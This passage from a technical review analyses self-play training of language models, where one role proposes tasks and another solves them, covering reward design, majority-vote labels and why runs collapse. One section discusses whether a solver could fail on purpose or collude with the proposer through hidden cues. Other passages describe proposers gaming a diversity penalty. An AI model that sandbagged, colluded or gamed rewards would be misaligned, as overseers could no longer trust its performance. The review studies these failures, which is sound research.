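For example, if 80% of answers are correct, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5. Setting λ = 0.5 halves all three numbers, so the advantage is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.2, which is still 0.5. The only exception is λ = 0, which removes the solver's reward. Zhao and colleagues list no value for λ in their training settings.

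The balance between the roles depends mainly on how many responses each contributes. Absolute Zero uses the same number of prompts for both. Giving the solver more prompts, or scaling up its advantages after normalization, would favour it. Normalization also amplifies small differences in reward. If every proposal in a batch earns a reward between 0.60 and 0.65, dividing by the small standard deviation makes those differences count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

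### What the solver earns

Without the cross terms, an answer can earn reward only by being correct and properly formatted. The two roles' rewards still conflict, since the proposer can gain when the solver fails, and papers often describe the roles as adversaries. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), for example, calls the solver's objective partially zero-sum with the proposer's. But its solver's reward is "solely determined by correctness", so it doesn't depend on the proposer's reward.

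Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, reach the same conclusion in a more extreme setting. Their proposer plants bugs in software for the solver to repair. They consider a hypothetical proposer that makes its tests fail at random, so that no repair can exceed a fixed success rate. They note that the solver could lower its success rate further but "has no incentive to".

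If a solver began to fail on purpose, its own reward would normally correct it. Those failures would score below average and become less likely. The correction would be weaker on kinds of task the solver always failed, because there would be no correct attempt to reinforce.

### What the proposer earns

The proposer's reward is highest when the current solver fails often but not always. The reward drops to zero when all eight attempts fail. Without that drop, the proposer would be rewarded most for tasks the solver never solves. Lu and colleagues' published algorithm has no such drop, so it relies on the document filter to exclude unanswerable questions.

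Wei and colleagues calculate the target solve rate for their own system. A valid bug earns 1 − 1.8s if its solve rate s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. They average the reward over the possible numbers of successes in eight attempts and find a single peak at "around 0.2". The average is 1.8 × F(P) − 0.8, which is Absolute Zero's expected reward scaled and shifted, so it peaks at the same place, 26%. The size of the penalty does not move the peak for any value they allow. It only changes how a bug with a solve rate of 0 or 1 compares with an invalid one, which earns −1.

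The proposer has to find this target from very noisy feedback. A task with a 10% success probability gets a reward of 0 in 43% of cases, 0.875 in 38% and 0.75 in 15%, so a single score is a poor measure of the task's difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that this noise explains why the trained model did almost as well when they replaced the solve-rate reward with one that depended only on whether a bug was valid.

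Changing the target solve rate has not helped either. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used Absolute Zero's code with a proposer reward that peaks at a solve rate of 50%, where a group of attempts gives the largest average advantage. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. A difference that small might disappear in repeated runs, but the result does not support the idea that 26% is too hard a target.

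### The proposer's short horizon

Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as capturing the model's "expected improvement" after training on a task, but their formula measures how often the solver currently fails. A task with a 25% solve rate earns 0.75 whether practising it would raise that rate to 100% or leave it unchanged.

Restoring the cross terms would not fix this, because they involve the solver's success with its present weights, while improvement depends on the weights it will have after training. Measuring improvement requires a different reward, such as one computed by training a copy of the solver and testing it, or by estimating the effect of training from gradients.

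Because of the short horizon, the proposer can drift over many updates towards tasks that the solver cannot learn. Suppose the solver has a 25% chance of success on two kinds of task: puzzles that use an unfamiliar programming technique, and multiplications of very long numbers. Both give the proposer an expected reward of 0.65. After fifty steps, the solver has mastered the technique, so those puzzles earn nothing. It has not improved at long multiplication, which still earns 0.65, so the update now shifts the proposer towards multiplication. If the solver improves at that too, the proposer can use longer numbers. Wei and colleagues give long multiplication as an example of how a proposer could settle on one narrow source of difficulty.

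The proposer ends up favoring unlearnable tasks because the others stop yielding reward once the solver has learned them. Schmidhuber's first curious agent could get stuck in front of white noise for the same reason. The proposer does not plan this shift, and it gets no reward for holding the solver back or for teaching it.

### How the roles still affect each other

*Survive or Collapse* describes the two objectives as coupled only through the pool of training tasks and through the proposer reward's dependence on the solver. This is true of the rewards. When the solver improves, tasks that used to earn the proposer a reward become too easy, so the proposer shifts to others, and the solver then practises on those. But the paper's implementation also couples the roles through shared weights. It uses one model with two prompts, so an update for one role changes how the model behaves in the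 other.

If a proposer update moves the weights by a small step in the direction g, the solver's expected reward changes by roughly the size of the step times the inner product of g and the solver's gradient. Learning to propose therefore helps the model solve when the inner product is positive and interferes with solving when it is negative. The sign depends on how much the two activities have in common inside the model, and neither reward formula determines it.

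Training one role may help the other in some systems and harm it in others. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, the proposer writes a problem in words along with its mathematical formulation and working code, and the solver has to reconstruct the formulation and code from the words alone, so the two jobs overlap heavily. Wei and colleagues' proposer mostly does the opposite of the solver's job, since it removes working code or brings back old bugs. When they trained only the proposer, the model got worse at repairing software.

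In one self-play system where the tasks are bugs to fix, training both roles gave better results than training only the solver. However, the solver-only version practised on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, while the full system kept writing new ones. The advantage could come from skills that carried over from writing bugs, or from the fresh supply of tasks.

A small replication of Absolute Zero ran into the same difficulty. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard describes a student project that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on modular arithmetic problems. For most of the run, the proposer could not format its tasks correctly, so the solver practised on problems the team had generated in advance. Around step 180 the proposer learned the format, and the solver's accuracy on held-out problems dropped. Wingard suspects that learning to format proposals interfered with solving.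 But the solver's training data also changed at that point, because valid proposals replaced the prepared problems. The run ended soon afterwards, too early to tell whether the drop would last.

Chae and colleagues looked for signs of coupling in the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning as the model settles on fewer ways of answering. It fell less when they stopped updating the proposer role, and they suggest that updates from two roles put twice as much pressure on the weights. This is weak evidence that one role affects the other, because the overall figure covers text from both roles, and text from an untrained role should stay more varied anyway.

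*CompassPlay* gives a better estimate of how much the proposer's reward contributes to the final result. It repeats Absolute Zero's training on the 7B coder model with three random seeds and compares those runs with a single run that trains only the solver.

| Version | Coding accuracy (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver reward only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
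| Both rewards | 56.9 | 47.7 |

Both rewards update the shared weights, but the solver's reward alone accounts for about four-fifths of the gain in coding and all of the gain in mathematics. The proposer's reward probably helps in coding, where the difference of 1.9 points is larger than the standard deviation of 0.7 across the three seeds. The mathematics difference is well within the noise.

The proposer does change during training. Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of a run and gave them all to the trained model and its starting model. Tasks from later stages were harder. Both models were fixed during this test, so the trend reflects a change in the tasks, not in the solver. The proposer's reward may not be the cause, since the tasks also change under solver-only training.

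### Looking for deliberate failure

No published study of proposer–solver training appears to report a solver failing on purpose to help the proposer, or the two roles coordinating to raise their rewards. The reported failures have simpler explanations. In *Survive or Collapse*, a solver rewarded for agreeing with its own other attempts converged on the same wrong answers. Those answers still earned the solver's own reward, which no longer measured correctness. In other runs, the training pool filled with programs with unpredictable outputs.

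Coordination between the two roles would also be hard to sustain under these rewards. Because one model plays both, the proposer might in principle hide a cue in a task that the solver could recognize. But the solver earns more every time it uses the cue to answer correctly. If it learned to do so reliably, the solve rate would reach 100% and the proposer would earn nothing. To keep the solve rate near 26%, the solver would have to ignore the cue most of the time, which would lower its own reward.

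The absence of reports is only modestly reassuring, because these experiments mainly measured accuracy, task difficulty and stability. To test this directly, researchers could give the solver the same tasks under two prompts, one of which adds that the task's author gets a higher reward when the solver fails. If that addition lowered the trained model's accuracy more than the starting model's, self-play would be a likely cause.

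### What training reinforces and what a model values

Words such as "earn" and "incentive" describe which outputs training makes more likely. They do not establish what, if anything, the trained model is trying to achieve. The reward is a number that the training code uses to change the weights after the model has finished writing, and the model itself does not receive it.

A proposer that writes harder tasks over time may have learned a set of habits, such as adding nested loops and long lists whenever it sees the proposer prompt. Or it may have learned a more general aim of making the solver fail, which it would pursue by other means if the usual ones stopped working. Both would earn the same reward in training, so the reward formula is not enough to tell which one the proposer learned.

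Changing what the proposer is told about the solver could show whether it aims to make the solver fail or only has fixed habits. Suppose the prompt truthfully says that the solver now handles nested loops easily but struggles with recursion. A model with fixed habits would keep writing nested loops, while one that aimed at failure would switch to recursion. But a model that switched might only be following the instruction to write a difficult task. To rule that out, the prompt would have to ask for something else, such as an easy exercise for a beginner, to see whether the model made it hard anyway. The "uh-oh moment" in Absolute Zero is much weaker evidence of aiming at failure, because the prompt had already told the model to challenge a test subject.

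Wei and colleagues point out that a proposer unaware of its setting might never find the strategies that would maximize its reward, even if it were superintelligent. A model can deliberately exploit the link between its solve rate and its reward only if it knows or guesses that the link exists. But trial and error can still reinforce an exploit that the model finds by accident.

Training can also change behaviour that the reward formula does not cover, as the drop in refusals after Absolute Zero training showed. Dropping the cross terms removes a direct reward for failing on purpose, but what the model learns as the proposer may still affect its behaviour as the solver, because the same weights produce both.

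## R-Zero: two copies of a model and answers decided by majority vote

Absolute Zero relies on a Python interpreter to decide which answers are correct, but no such program exists for mathematics questions in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the interpreter with a majority vote among the solver's own answers, and gives the two roles separate weights. The paper first appeared in August 2025. The 2026 ICLR version includes longer runs, in which the early gains partly reverse.

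### How a round works

Both roles start as copies of one base model. Each round trains them in turn:

1. The solver is frozen while the proposer trains for 5 steps. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The proposer's reward depends on how much those ten answers agree.
2. The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
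3. A filter keeps the questions whose most common answer came up three to seven times.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

If p is the share of the ten attempts that gave the most common answer, the proposer earns:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5| − repetition penalty, or 0 if this is negative

The penalty applies to questions with similar wording. A program groups the questions in a batch by how many word sequences they share, and each question loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. A question in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. Without the penalty, the rewards are:

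| Attempts giving the most common answer | Proposer's reward | Does the solver train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | No |
| 8 | 0.4 | No |
| 7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 1 (all different) | 0.2 | No |

The formula resembles Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, but p measures agreement rather than correctness. Absolute Zero withholds the reward for tasks that the solver never solves. R-Zero can't do this because it has no way to check whether any of the ten answers is right.

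### One question, ten attempts

One question that turns up in this kind of training is how many ways the letters of MATHEMATICS can be arranged so that no two vowels are adjacent. The seven consonants include two Ms and two Ts, so they have 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260 arrangements. They leave eight gaps, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them for the vowels. The vowels A, A, E and I have 4!/2! = 12 orders, so the answer is 1,260 × 70 × 12 = 1,058,400.

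Suppose five of the solver's ten attempts reach this number and the other five make various mistakes. Then p is 0.5, the proposer earns 1, and the pseudo-label is correct.

Suppose instead that the solver treats the two As as different letters in five attempts and gets 2,116,800, gets the right answer in three, and gets something else in two. Again p is 0.5 and the proposer's reward is 1, but the pseudo-label is wrong. During training, the solver makes five fresh attempts at the question. If three repeat the mistake and two are right, each wrong attempt has an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

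*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how wrong majority answers reinforce themselves in a related method that also trains on majority votes. Training on a wrong answer makes the model give it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. False majorities were also much more frequent on harder questions, and R-Zero's proposer learns to avoid easy ones.

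### Ambiguous and impossible questions

The proposer earns reward for questions that split the solver's answers, and an ambiguous question can do this without being hard. One generated question has a mayor assign each of 20 houses "a unique color from a palette of 10 colors", with no two neighbours alike, and asks how many ways there are to do it. If "unique" means that no two houses share a colour, there are none. If it means that each house has one colour, there are 10 × 9¹⁹. A solver that answers both readings perfectly but picks between them at random earns the proposer 0.75 on average, about the same as a clear, hard question that the solver gets right half the time.

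Some of R-Zero's questions have no answer. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) prints samples to show the questions getting harder from round to round. The first asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. A square always has an odd number of divisors, so no such n exists. The fifth-round sample on the same theme calls n "super-divisible" if φ(n) leaves a prime remainder when divided by each divisor of n. No number qualifies, because 1 divides every n and always leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime. The paper presents both as genuine problems. If half of the solver's attempts still give the same number, such a question earns full reward and that number becomes the pseudo-label.

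Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a theoretical result that links how much a solver can still learn to the variance of its reward, which is greatest at 50%. When the reward comes from a vote, though, this is how much better the solver can get at reproducing the majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Gains over three rounds

The abstract gives gains of 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The second figure includes mathematics as well as general reasoning. It matches the rise from 27.10 to 34.64 that *R-Diverse* lists for an overall average of four numbers, one of which is the mathematics score. The tables in the conference version give gains of 7.36 on mathematics and 4.81 on three general benchmarks.

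The size of the gain also depends on how one scores the starting model. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares R-Zero's first author, reports a score of 46.17 for the same model on the same seven mathematics benchmarks before training and 49.10 after R-Zero's best round, a gain of only 2.9 points. The two papers differ mainly in their scores for the untrained model, since their trained scores are close. On Minerva, for example, the untrained model scores 38.24 in one paper and 51.84 in the other.

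Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer, which shows how much the proposer's reward contributes to mathematics scores:

| Base model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

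Training the proposer accounts for two-thirds of the gain on the 4B Qwen model and about a third on the 8B one. In Absolute Zero it accounts for only a fifth, possibly because the untrained proposer there still changes along with the solver, whereas R-Zero's stays fixed.

### Longer runs

To check the pseudo-labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the labels with GPT-4o's answers. The labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also seemed to get harder, since the solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. Some of that drop may come from flawed questions, because GPT-4o's answer was treated as correct even when a question had no correct answer.

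The conference version adds a fourth round. The 4B model's mathematics score rose to about 49 by the third round and fell to 46.52 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner, with a 1.7B model peaking after the second round and a 0.6B model after the first. *Questioning the Questions* continued the 4B run to ten rounds, by which time the model scored 34.60, more than 11 points below its score before self-play training.

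The conference version also rechecks the labels with a different judge, Gemini, and reports accuracies of 71% in the first round, 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth. All these figures depend on another language model being right. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about videos, gets the true answers by running a program, so it can check majority votes without relying on a language model's judgment. A majority vote among eight attempts would have mislabelled 57% of the questions for its 4B model and 48% for its 8B model.

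Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, because the 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that a model declines because it loses variety and amplifies its own biases when it trains only on text it has generated. However, the comparison between the two models doesn't rule out wrong labels as the main cause, since small models may be more sensitive to errors. *Survive or Collapse* tests agreement-based rewards more directly by holding other parts of the system fixed.

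### Two sets of weights

Because R-Zero's two roles have separate weights, learning to write questions can't make the solver worse at answering them, except through the questions themselves.

The two roles still have opposing objectives, but these concern how consistently the solver answers. Training pushes the solver towards giving the same answer to a question every time, and pushes the proposer towards questions the solver doesn't yet answer consistently. The solver's votes determine both the proposer's reward and its own training targets, so the solver's errors affect both roles even though they share no weights.

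Huang and colleagues tested a version in which one model plays both roles. Its mathematics scores peaked after one round:

| Round | Separate weights: score | Labels correct | Shared weights: score | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

R-Zero suggests that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Each version's labels come from its own question set, so the shared model might also be writing worse questions. Separate weights delayed the decline by two rounds but did not prevent it.

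Learning to propose problems doesn't seem to help a model much with solving them in this setup. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, evaluated the trained proposers on the same mathematics tests as the solvers. After five rounds, the 8B proposer scored 38.8, compared with 38.9 for the base model. The 4B proposer improved from 30.1 to 32.8, but the 4B solver reached 38.3.

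### Varied wording, similar questions

Several groups have tried to extend R-Zero's early gains, mostly by making the questions more varied. R-Zero already penalizes repetition, and removing that penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76. But the penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so a proposer can satisfy it without writing anything new.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that R-Zero's questions became less varied over the first 50 training steps, with a measure of distinct word pairs falling from 35 to below 20. The measure then recovered, but mainly because the questions had become much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. Yu and colleagues regard this as reward hacking because the longer questions look more varied and harder to answer but don't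 require deeper reasoning.

The R-Few method uses human examples as anchors, drawn from a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The proposer's prompt includes up to five of them, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the 8B model scored 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with 1% of the human data and 56.7 with 5%. General-Reasoner, which trained on the whole collection, scored 56.0. The 4B model scored 48.2 with R-Zero and 50.7 with 5%, still well below General-Reasoner's 54.3.

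Five percent is still about 11,600 questions with answers. Yu and colleagues did not separate the effect of showing these examples to the proposer from the effect of training the solver on them, so some of the gain may be ordinary supervised learning. They found that the proposer still needs training, since without it the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0.

*R-Diverse* looks for questions that pose the same problem in different words. The MATHEMATICS question above appears in three phrasings among its samples, and a comparison of word sequences can treat these as different questions. A separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, and the method then compares the programs. It penalizes the proposer for questions that resemble others in the batch or any stored from earlier rounds. The solver also practises on some of those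 earlier questions so that it doesn't forget old skills.

GPT-4o judged 71% of R-Zero's questions to be repeats of earlier ones at first, and 84% by the fifth round. With the new penalties, the share fell from 59% to 53%. GPT-4o was instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the trend is more informative than the percentages themselves. On mathematics, the 4B model with the penalties reached 52.6 in the fifth round, while ordinary R-Zero fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth. Removing the memory-based part lowered the score by about 3 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by about 2.

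Vocabulary dropout is a cruder approach, in which Dineen and colleagues ban the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of its tokens in each batch, except those the format needs. Because the banned set keeps changing, a proposer that repeats one template soon loses some of the words for it. In their ordinary R-Zero run, the 8B proposer was using templates by the fifth round, with questions such as how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies with five trays that hold 12 each. Only 6.4% of its questions passed the difficulty filter, compared with 17.6% when a quarter of the tokens were banned.

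After five rounds, the 8B solver averaged 43.8 with the ban and 39.4 without it. The untrained model averaged 38.9, so ordinary R-Zero had added only 0.5 points. These are averages of three runs, but the largest gains came on the AMC and AIME competition tests, where scores varied a lot between runs. For the 4B model, banning 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, and banning 25% lowered it to 36.5.

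There is better evidence that variety itself helps. The team kept only the 8B proposers' questions whose stated answers matched those of a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the set written with tokens banned scored 41.3, and the one trained on the ordinary set scored 38.2. Because both sets were filtered this way, bad labels can't easily explain the difference.

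But the ban made the proposer less accurate. By the fifth round, its own answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 38% without the ban. Dineen and colleagues trained the solver on those answers instead of R-Zero's majority vote, which is also unreliable.

### Rejecting bad questions

More varied questions can still be ambiguous or impossible. Dineen and colleagues write that solver disagreement "cannot separate hard problems from ill-posed ones". *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) added a reward for disagreement between different solvers, including one from another model family, which can reveal errors that one solver makes consistently. It raised scores on three competition benchmarks by 1.34 points on average, although the new version also had an extra round of proposer training. An ambiguous question can still earn this reward, because it can cause disagreement between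 solvers as easily as within one.

Huang and colleagues expected the difficulty filter to remove many bad questions, since very low agreement among the solver's answers often means that a question is unclear. The filter does help overall, as the 4B model's general reasoning score fell from 31.15 to 26.69 without it. But *Questioning the Questions* found that it also raises the share of invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of R-Zero's questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth, but only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter. A likely reason is that the solver's answers agree more often on clear questions, so the filter discards more of them as too easy.

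Estimates of the problem's size differ widely. In Dineen and colleagues' fifth round, GPT-4.1-mini judged about 90% of the filtered questions well-posed. Their proposer had drifted towards simple word problems, which are harder to pose badly, and a weaker judge may also miss flaws like the one about divisors of squares.

A further experiment in *Questioning the Questions* shows that invalid questions make training less effective. It compares two training sets that share 766 valid questions. One set adds 507 invalid questions, and the other adds versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol repaired while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The 4B model scored 46.17 before training, 46.54 after training on the set with invalid questions, and 49.91 after training on the set with repaired ones.

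The paper's own method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. If the solver gives this answer in more than half of its attempts, the proposer loses reward and the question stays out of training. To limit repetition, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from its batch, and a match with any of them cancels the reward. With both checks, the 4B model reached its best score, 51.92, in the tenth round. The score declined mildly without the repetition check but stayed above the base model's, whereas it collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check.

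By the tenth round, the solver rejected 86% of invalid questions in a held-out test, but also about 40% of valid ones. Losing valid questions is tolerable because the proposer can always write more. On valid questions from the tenth round, the majority answer used as the label was right 55% of the time with R-Quest, compared with 2% with R-Zero. R-Quest needs outside help at the start, because the solver learns to spot invalid questions from examples that R-Zero generated. GPT-5.6-Sol judged which of those examples were invalid and worked out reference answers for the rest.

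## An experiment on why self-play collapses

R-Zero's decline had several possible causes, including wrong labels and flawed or repetitive questions. *Survive or Collapse* tries to separate such causes by changing one part of a self-play system at a time. The parts are the proposer's reward, the solver's reward and the data gate, which filters proposed tasks before they enter training. The paper concludes that the gate matters most.

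All runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base, use one set of weights for both roles and last at most 700 steps. At each step, the model gets eight prompts in each role and writes sixteen responses to each prompt.

### Two tasks, seven configurations

The main task is Absolute Zero's deduction puzzle, in which the model predicts the output of a Python function. The second task has the same form but uses a tiny language that the team made up, with two whole-number variables and fifteen operators. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y)) means "if x is greater than y, then x − y, otherwise x × y", so x = 3 and y = 5 give 15. The model did not see this language in pretraining, and every valid expression has exactly one value, whereas some Python programs give different outputs on different runs.

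Each reward comes in two versions:

- The solver earns either 1 for matching the interpreter's output, or the share of its sixteen attempts that gave the same answer. In the second version, an answer that nine attempts share earns 9/16 even if it is wrong.
- The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate over eight separate attempts. One version checks those attempts against the interpreter's output, and the other against the output that the proposer itself claimed for its program.

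With the gate on, a Python task enters the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any response that parses gets in.

| Proposer checked against | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Interpreter | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
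| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run that used the gate learned, while every run without it ended below 0.01. The runs split the same way on tests of predicting inputs and writing code. In the small language, only the solvers rewarded for agreement fell well below the starting score.

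### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose the correct output of a program is 7. Nine of the sixteen attempts answer 8, four answer 7, and three give other numbers, all different. The rewards are 9/16, 4/16 and 1/16. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.84 for the wrong answer 8, −0.69 for the right answer 7 and −1.61 for the rest, so training reinforces the wrong answer, as can happen with R-Zero's majority votes. Once all sixteen attempts agree, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, and the only remaining pressure on the solver is a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model.

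Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse the same reward in a simplified model of training on one problem. They prove that training with too little exploration almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. Exploration here means any term in the reward or the loss that keeps the answers spread out.

This doesn't yet explain an accuracy of 0.002, because if each task settled on its own first majority, the solver would still be right wherever that majority was right. Something must push the tasks towards wrong answers together. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a model trained on majority votes. After the collapse, the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question, and a model that always gives the same answer earns full reward for agreement.

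Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how a model can get there. Some parameters shift the answers to all problems in the same direction, for instance by favouring one particular number. Each problem's own preference strengthens only through its share of the training, which shrinks as the number of problems grows. The shared preference collects a push from every problem at once. While the model is still undecided, a slight shared lean tilts the votes, and the tilted votes then reinforce the lean. With few problems, each one settles on its own answer before the lean gets large. With many, the lean wins. In Ding's model the changeover comes at about

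critical number of problems ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial random lean, λ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was built to explain a finding by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Their majority-vote training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more.

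The ungated agreement runs in *Survive or Collapse* fit this pattern. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy reached almost 1, which means that its attempts agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong.

### Programs without a stable output

The solvers rewarded for true outputs gained no reward by agreeing on a wrong answer, but on Python they collapsed too. A Python function might, for example, remove duplicates from a list of words by turning it into a set and back into a list. Python can order such a set differently each time it starts. With three distinct words there are six possible outputs, and the recorded answer is whichever one the interpreter happened to produce. Even a solver that traces the program perfectly has to guess the order, and it may be right only one time in six.

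This gives the proposer a high reward, about 0.83 if the solver succeeds one time in six. Absolute Zero gives the proposer nothing when every attempt fails, but the published formula lacks this rule, so a program with completely unpredictable output receives the full reward of 1. Without the gate, these programs enter the pool and the solver trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* reports that the pool filled with programs whose output depended on this kind of random ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. The solver's reward was then a poor measure of its reasoning.

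Random rewards alone should slow learning without wiping out what the model could already do. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, prove that randomly flipping a fraction ε < 1/2 of right-or-wrong verdicts shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε times its size but keeps its direction. They confirmed this for flips of up to 30%. When they flipped the same fraction by a shared rule, which favoured short wrong answers over long right ones, the update lost that direction. So the fall from 0.14 to 0.002 suggests that the bad programs had something in common. If many of them shared one recorded output, such as an empty string, a solver could earn reward on all of them by always giving that output. Looking at the collapsed solvers' answers would show whether this happened.

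In the small language, every expression has a stable value, and the solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near the baseline without a gate.

### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

On Python, with the gate off and a solver rewarded for agreement, the run collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward depended on the true outputs (a "grounded" proposer) than when it depended on the proposer's own claims. Both runs ended near zero. A grounded proposer might be expected to do less damage, so the paper calls the faster collapse the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

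Its explanation is that the truth-checked proposer writes cleaner programs. The solver's answers scatter when a program is muddled. If all sixteen answers differ, each earns 1/16, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing. On a clean program, the answers cluster from the start, and the agreement reward can reinforce the most common one. The solver therefore reaches consensus sooner, though its reward doesn't require that consensus to be correct.

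There may be a second cause. The truth-checked proposer gets the most reward for tasks the solver answers wrongly, and rewarding agreement on those tasks reinforces the wrong answers. A proposer that relies on its own claims is worse at finding such tasks, because its claims are often wrong too.

Neither explanation is complete. The same pair of rewards with the gate on reached 0.67, so clean programs and a search for the solver's mistakes don't produce collapse by themselves. The tasks that the gate would have rejected must turn a quick consensus into a false one. The paper argues elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that clean tasks are the fastest route to it. In the small language, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, so the better-informed proposer was associated with less damage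 there. The paradox rests on the speed of collapse in one pair of runs, and I would not conclude much from it without repeats.

### Letting some bad tasks through

The team then replaced the on/off gate with a leaky one. Every task that passes the check still enters the pool, and a task that fails enters with probability ε. If half of all proposals fail and ε is 40%, bad tasks make up about 29% of the pool. These runs used the agreement reward for the solver and based the proposer's reward on the proposer's own claims.

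With no leak, the agreement reward exceeded the solver's true accuracy on training tasks by 0.16, and test accuracy on Python outputs was 0.674. A 5% leak raised the gap to 0.44 but barely changed test accuracy, which was 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. The failure didn't show in a broader average over several kinds of test, which was 0.329 with the 40% leak, slightly above its starting value. The gap in training gives an earlier warning, but computing it requires true answers, which a system like R-Zero doesn't have.

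A further test kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let it leak 5%. This run scored 0.420 at step 450, against 0.674 for the strict run, and 0.481 at step 500, against 0.686. The paper takes this as evidence that loosening the gate hurts even after training has stabilised. But the same 5% leak did almost no harm when it was present from the first step. Either a late leak is much worse than an early one, for no obvious reason, or scores can differ by 0.2 from run to run. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show which is true. Variation of that size could easily explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.71, but not the one between 0.67 and 0.01.

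### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

On Python, the gate clearly decides the outcome for the rewards tested. The small language supports the claim less well. Without a gate, the outcome there depended on the solver's reward, and one ungated solver checked against true outputs scored 0.58, close to the 0.60 to 0.63 of the gated runs. With 150 test expressions, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so these are hard to tell apart. The paper's explanation is that the language makes a gate unnecessary by allowing only definite outputs. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to solvers checked against true outputs needing a gate where those outputs can be unstable.

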